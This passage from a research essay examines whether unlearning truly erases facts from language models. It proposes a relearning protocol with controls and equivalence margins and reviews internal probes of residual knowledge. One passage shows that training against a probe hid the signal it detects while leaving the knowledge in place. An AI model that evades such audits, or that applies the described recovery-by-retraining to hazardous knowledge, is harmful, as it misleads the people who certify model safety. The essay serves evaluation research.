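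The retraining material matters as much as the amount. MCU and JensUn have done well when tested on facts left out of the retraining, while UNDO and filtering have done well when the model is retrained on the forgotten material itself. Each pair may not have been tested under the other's conditions.

The score a model can get without any knowledge also depends on the test. It is close to zero when the model has to name a date or place, 25% when it guesses among four options, and possibly much higher when the options give clues. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data. These often raised scores on the hazardous questions, although they should have taught the models nothing true. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models exploit clues in the test.

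## What evidence would show that knowledge has been erased?

The strongest evidence would come from a relearning test in which the unlearned model has no advantage over a control model that was never trained on the facts. Given the same training on the forgotten facts, the unlearned model should learn them no faster than the control. When both models are trained on only some of the facts, the unlearned model should also do no better than the control on the rest.

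The test needs to measure both relearning speed and the return of facts not shown during relearning, because a model can pass either part and still have the knowledge. Unshown facts can fail to return if unlearning displaced each fact separately, and relearning can be slow if unlearning pushed an answer far below the control's level. Lee and colleagues compared relearning speed with a control's, and Yoon and colleagues compared unshown facts, but they tested different models.

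If knowledge has been erased, no way of retraining the model will give it a reliable advantage over the control. Finding one such advantage therefore refutes a claim of erasure, while a failed attempt at recovery only makes the claim more plausible.

### Why a failed recovery proves little

An attempt to recover knowledge can fail because the method is too weak, the experimenter stopped too soon, or the model is too damaged to answer anything.

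Xu and colleagues show how much the amount of retraining matters. They retrained the unlearned Yi-6B model that no change of prompt could restore, using different amounts of three kinds of text. Unlearning had cut the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. The table shows its accuracy after retraining.

| Amount of retraining text, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
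|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The smallest amount of unrelated text produced no recovery, but ten times as much restored most of the accuracy. An experimenter who had stopped at the smallest amount would have missed the recovery.

The wording of the test matters too. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small open models some invented facts, then used several methods to make them forget four of them. They also trained a control for each model on the same stream of text without the four facts. Some unlearned models came close to the control on the phrasings used in training. But on new paraphrases, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned the facts, so some of the knowledge was still there.

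A test that consists only of questions is also easy to defeat. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the scores a model gave to the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that did not involve training.

Damage is harder to rule out, because a badly damaged model meets both parts of the standard. When Xu and colleagues used a higher learning rate for unlearning, retraining on the forget set raised accuracy to only 2.1%. They classify this as irreversible forgetting. But accuracy on the retain set also stayed at 1.8%, down from 65.5%. An undamaged model that had never seen the forget set would presumably have learned much more from the same training. A test for erasure therefore also has to check that the model can still learn new facts, since a model may fail to relearn the old ones because it can no longer learn at all.

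### A protocol

The following procedure combines these requirements:

1. Choose facts whose answers nobody could guess, and split them at random into a set for retraining, T, and a held-out set, V. Set aside a third set, N, of equally difficult facts that neither model has learned.
2. Build the control by repeating the original training without the facts in T and V. Train several controls with different random seeds.
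3. Before retraining, compare the probabilities that the models give to the correct answers, using wording that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.
4. Retrain copies of each model on T, on retained material and on unrelated text. Use several learning rates and continue well past the point where the control has learned T.
5. Compare how much training on T each model needs to reach a chosen accuracy on T, and how accurate each one is on V after every kind of retraining.
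6. Teach both models the facts in N. If the unlearned model learns these much more slowly than the control, it is damaged, and its slow relearning of T is not evidence of erasure.

The control is easiest to build for facts learned in fine-tuning, because the experimenter only has to repeat the fine-tuning without them. For facts from pretraining, the control is a model trained from scratch on data that excludes them. A developer who plans ahead can avoid some of this retraining by inventing several hundred facts and adding a random half to the training data. After applying unlearning to that half, the experimenter compares how quickly the model learns each half, though the result applies directly only to invented facts.

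The third step matters because a small difference in starting probabilities can look like savings or hide them. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by training the once-capable model to imitate the control. That works for research, but the extra training changes the model, so a developer can't use this method to certify a model for release. An experimenter could instead compare only facts with similar starting probabilities, as Zhou did in one analysis. Another option is to put the control through the same unlearning procedure, to give it the same handicap. But gradient ascent on a fact trains the control on that fact's text, even though it makes the answer less likely.

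For the fifth step, *Lost but not erased* provides a simple way to measure how many training steps relearning takes. Its experiments tested speech models every 100 steps and interpolated between the two tests on either side of an accuracy threshold. If a model never reaches the threshold, the experimenter should record that it needed more than the maximum number of steps allowed, since leaving out the slowest cases would make relearning look faster than it was.

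*Lost but not erased* computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole trained models. Zhou resamples facts within each training run, so those intervals do not show how much the savings would vary across new runs. Testing a single model on thousands of questions has the same limitation.

A result may also hold for only one kind of material. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained controls. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control after the same retraining, but on pictures of celebrities, every one produced more.

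### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer tries four methods of unlearning the same 200 facts, each on a separate copy of a model. The developer then retrains each copy on half of the facts (T) and tests it on the other half (V).

| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Updates to reach 80% on T | Savings | Accuracy on V after retraining on T | Updates to reach 80% on N |
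|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4% | 60 | – | 5% | 61 |
| A | 3% | 36 | 40% | 31% | 60 |
| B | 4% | 42 | 30% | 5% | 62 |
| C | 0% | 150 | −150% | 1% | 155 |
| D | 4% | 58 | 3% | 6% | 60 |

Accuracy before retraining is not enough to show that the facts have been erased. All four methods seem to have erased them by that measure, and C looks best. But A relearns T in 24 fewer updates than the control and recovers many of the facts in V, so much of its knowledge has survived. B would pass a test that used only unshown facts, but it relearns T in 18 fewer updates than the control. C learns everything slowly, including facts it has never seen, so the method has damaged the model.

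Only D might have lost the facts. It needed two fewer updates than the control, and a second training run could easily reverse such a small difference. To decide whether D passes, the developer must know how much the results vary between runs and how large a difference would matter.

### How close is close enough?

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if two models were the same. A nonsignificant result may mean that the models are the same or that the experiment was too small to show a difference. *Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are effectively the same. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be negligible, called the margin. Afterward, the researcher checks whether the data rule out anything larger.

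The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference equally far below zero. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. Suppose the developer of D had chosen a margin of 10 percentage points of savings. If repeated runs gave an interval from −2% to 8%, D would count as equivalent to the control. An interval from −15% to 21% would leave the question open. A significance test would find "no significant difference" in both cases. Only the upper limit matters for erasure, but the lower limit helps to detect damage.

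Screening a model for traces of forgotten facts can give a very different result from testing whether it is equivalent to a model that never learned them. Yang and Yeung screened 820 unlearned models, and 322 passed. Only 28% of those 322 were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

An earlier version of the same screen could not have failed any model. It ranked four forgotten facts against four never-learned facts. There are 70 ways to choose four items from eight, so the most extreme ranking had a 1 in 70 probability of occurring by chance. The researchers were testing up to 20 unlearned models at once, so they needed a probability of at most 1 in 400 to fail a model. They then used 16 never-learned facts instead of four, which required more questions but no additional training. This lowered the probability of the most extreme ranking to 1 in 4,845, and 498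 of the 820 models failed.

Choosing the margin is difficult because two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models. Zhou had planned to measure savings at a point where two versions of a model, one that had learned a fact and one that had not, behaved equivalently. The margin, set in advance, was a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.03 between their predicted answers. The distance never fell below about 0.042, which Zhou first attributed to a failure of the training. But models with the same history and different seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even two models that had learned the same things would have failed a margin of 0.03.

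Yang and Yeung found the same problem in their own criteria. They had set a limit of 0.5 nats on damage to retained facts. They set the same limit for a "round-trip" test, in which an unlearned model relearns the forgotten facts and should then match the original model on other text. Their controls met all the criteria in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the original model failed the round trip in 31 cases, largely because the extra training on the facts changed it. Repeated trainings of the same control differed by as much as 0.93 nats for nine facts in ten, and by more in some model families. Experimenters should therefore run each test on the control before using that test to judge an unlearned model.

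Variation between seeds shows when a margin is too narrow, but not how wide a margin is acceptable. A difference of 0.93 nats multiplies a probability by about 2.5, which might matter a great deal for a private record. Averaging over more runs lets experimenters detect smaller differences and so judge an unlearning *method* more strictly. But a developer usually releases one model, and an experimenter can show at most that this model falls within the range of the controls.

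### Evidence from inside the model

Measuring a model's activations takes much less compute than a full relearning test. Xu and colleagues measure *representation drift*. In each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most on forget-set text, then measure how far unlearning has moved the average activation along them. The drift is the mean over all layers. The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates, with retraining on the forget set.

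| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: unlearned → retrained | Drift: unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | under 0.1% → 2.1% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three models, but before retraining, the one that would not recover had clearly drifted more than the two that would. However, that model is the ruined one described above, so its large drift is a sign of damage, not selective erasure.

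No single drift threshold works for every model, either. In Qwen3-14B, one run of gradient ascent produced a drift of 40.4, but retraining still raised accuracy on the forget set from 48.4% to 77.0%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, negative preference optimization at a high learning rate produced a drift of 1.3, yet retraining raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%.

Xu and colleagues describe one set of results as seemingly irreversible forgetting without widespread damage. Changing only the most influential weights lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half the usual amount of retain-set text raised it only to 46.9%. But the model still had much of its original accuracy after unlearning, and the retraining included none of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

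In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an internal measurement can predict recovery. Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name. For each question, they estimate which words the model's internal states in its middle and later layers would lead to at the output. The estimate uses a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in one layer's state alters a later layer's state, averaged over ordinary text. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The author's name counts as accessible if part of it ranks among the top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers.

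Song and colleagues count only questions for which the model does not actually produce the name. They then place the unlearned model on a scale between the control and the original:

J-Access = (unlearned − control) / (original − control)

Each term is the share of those questions for which the name is accessible. A score of 0 means no more access than in the control, and 1 means as much access as in the original model.

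They applied this to 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors by eight different methods. In 85% of the models, the names were more accessible than in the control, and the median score was 0.69. They then retrained a sample of the models on questions about some forgotten authors and tested them on others, giving the control the same retraining. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score correlated less strongly, at 0.35, with the share of answers that returned beyond the control's share. Among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, where a developer would most want a warning, this correlation was only 0.18, perhaps partly because those models resemble one another more.

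J-Access did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, and that retraining reopens it. If so, the score would reflect the state of the route and reveal little about any single fact, which fits the idea of a shared displacement.

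They also trained models with a penalty on J-Access. As the penalty increased, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of unshown answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. A separate measure of erasure, based on copying internal states between models, barely changed. The training had evidently removed the signal that J-Access detects and left the knowledge in place. By contrast, some models unlearned with gradient difference scored 0.09 without being trained to lower the score, and only 2.5% of their answers returned.

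Song and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure as an independent check rather than a training target. Similarly, if a developer adjusts a method until it passes one relearning test, someone else should evaluate it with different retraining data.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. They then estimate how much of this information the original and unlearned models share, and call that amount *residual knowledge*. It can be at most one bit, because a text either belongs to the forget set or doesn't. On TOFU, residual knowledge ranged from 0.07 to 0.45 bits across five unlearning methods and three models, compared with 0.002 or 0.003 bits for models retrained without the forget set. Models with more residual knowledge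 also recovered more after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71.

This measure shows whether a model can recognize the forgotten texts, not whether it retains their content. A model that refuses every question about a forgotten author has to distinguish those questions from others, but it could do so without retaining anything else about the author. This difference may help explain why Goel and colleagues rate RMU the most thorough of their five methods, while Song and colleagues find a median J-Access of 0.88 in RMU models. A high score on either measure is a good reason to run a relearning test, though neither measure can replace one.

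### Does erasure make sense for public facts?

One might object that a capable model can infer many public facts from others, or relearn them from almost any source. If so, it is unclear what erasing those facts would mean, or why it would be worth the effort.

Comparing the unlearned model with a matched control already accounts for both inference and fast learning. The unlearned model is allowed to infer anything the control can, and if the control learns a fact in four updates, the unlearned model passes as long as it needs at least four. But when the control learns that fast, there is little room to measure savings, so the experimenter should lower the learning rate or track the probability of the answer after each update.

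Deciding which text to exclude from the control's training data is harder. To keep a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, a developer might have to remove most text about Paris or France, and the control would then lack much other knowledge. A narrower filter would leave enough text for the control to infer the answer. Each filter sets a clear but different standard, so a claim that a public fact has been erased is incomplete without a description of the filter.

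Whether erasure is worthwhile depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. Someone who has a textbook can teach its contents to the control as well, so erasure removes only the unlearned model's advantage in relearning them. Erasure provides almost no protection if that advantage is 20 updates, but it provides substantial protection if the control needs thousands of steps to learn a technical field and a merely suppressed model needs a hundred.

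For a private record, the attacker usually doesn't have the answer and so can't teach it to any model. The danger is that retraining on other material will bring the record back, so the comparison on facts left out of the retraining is the more important part of the test.
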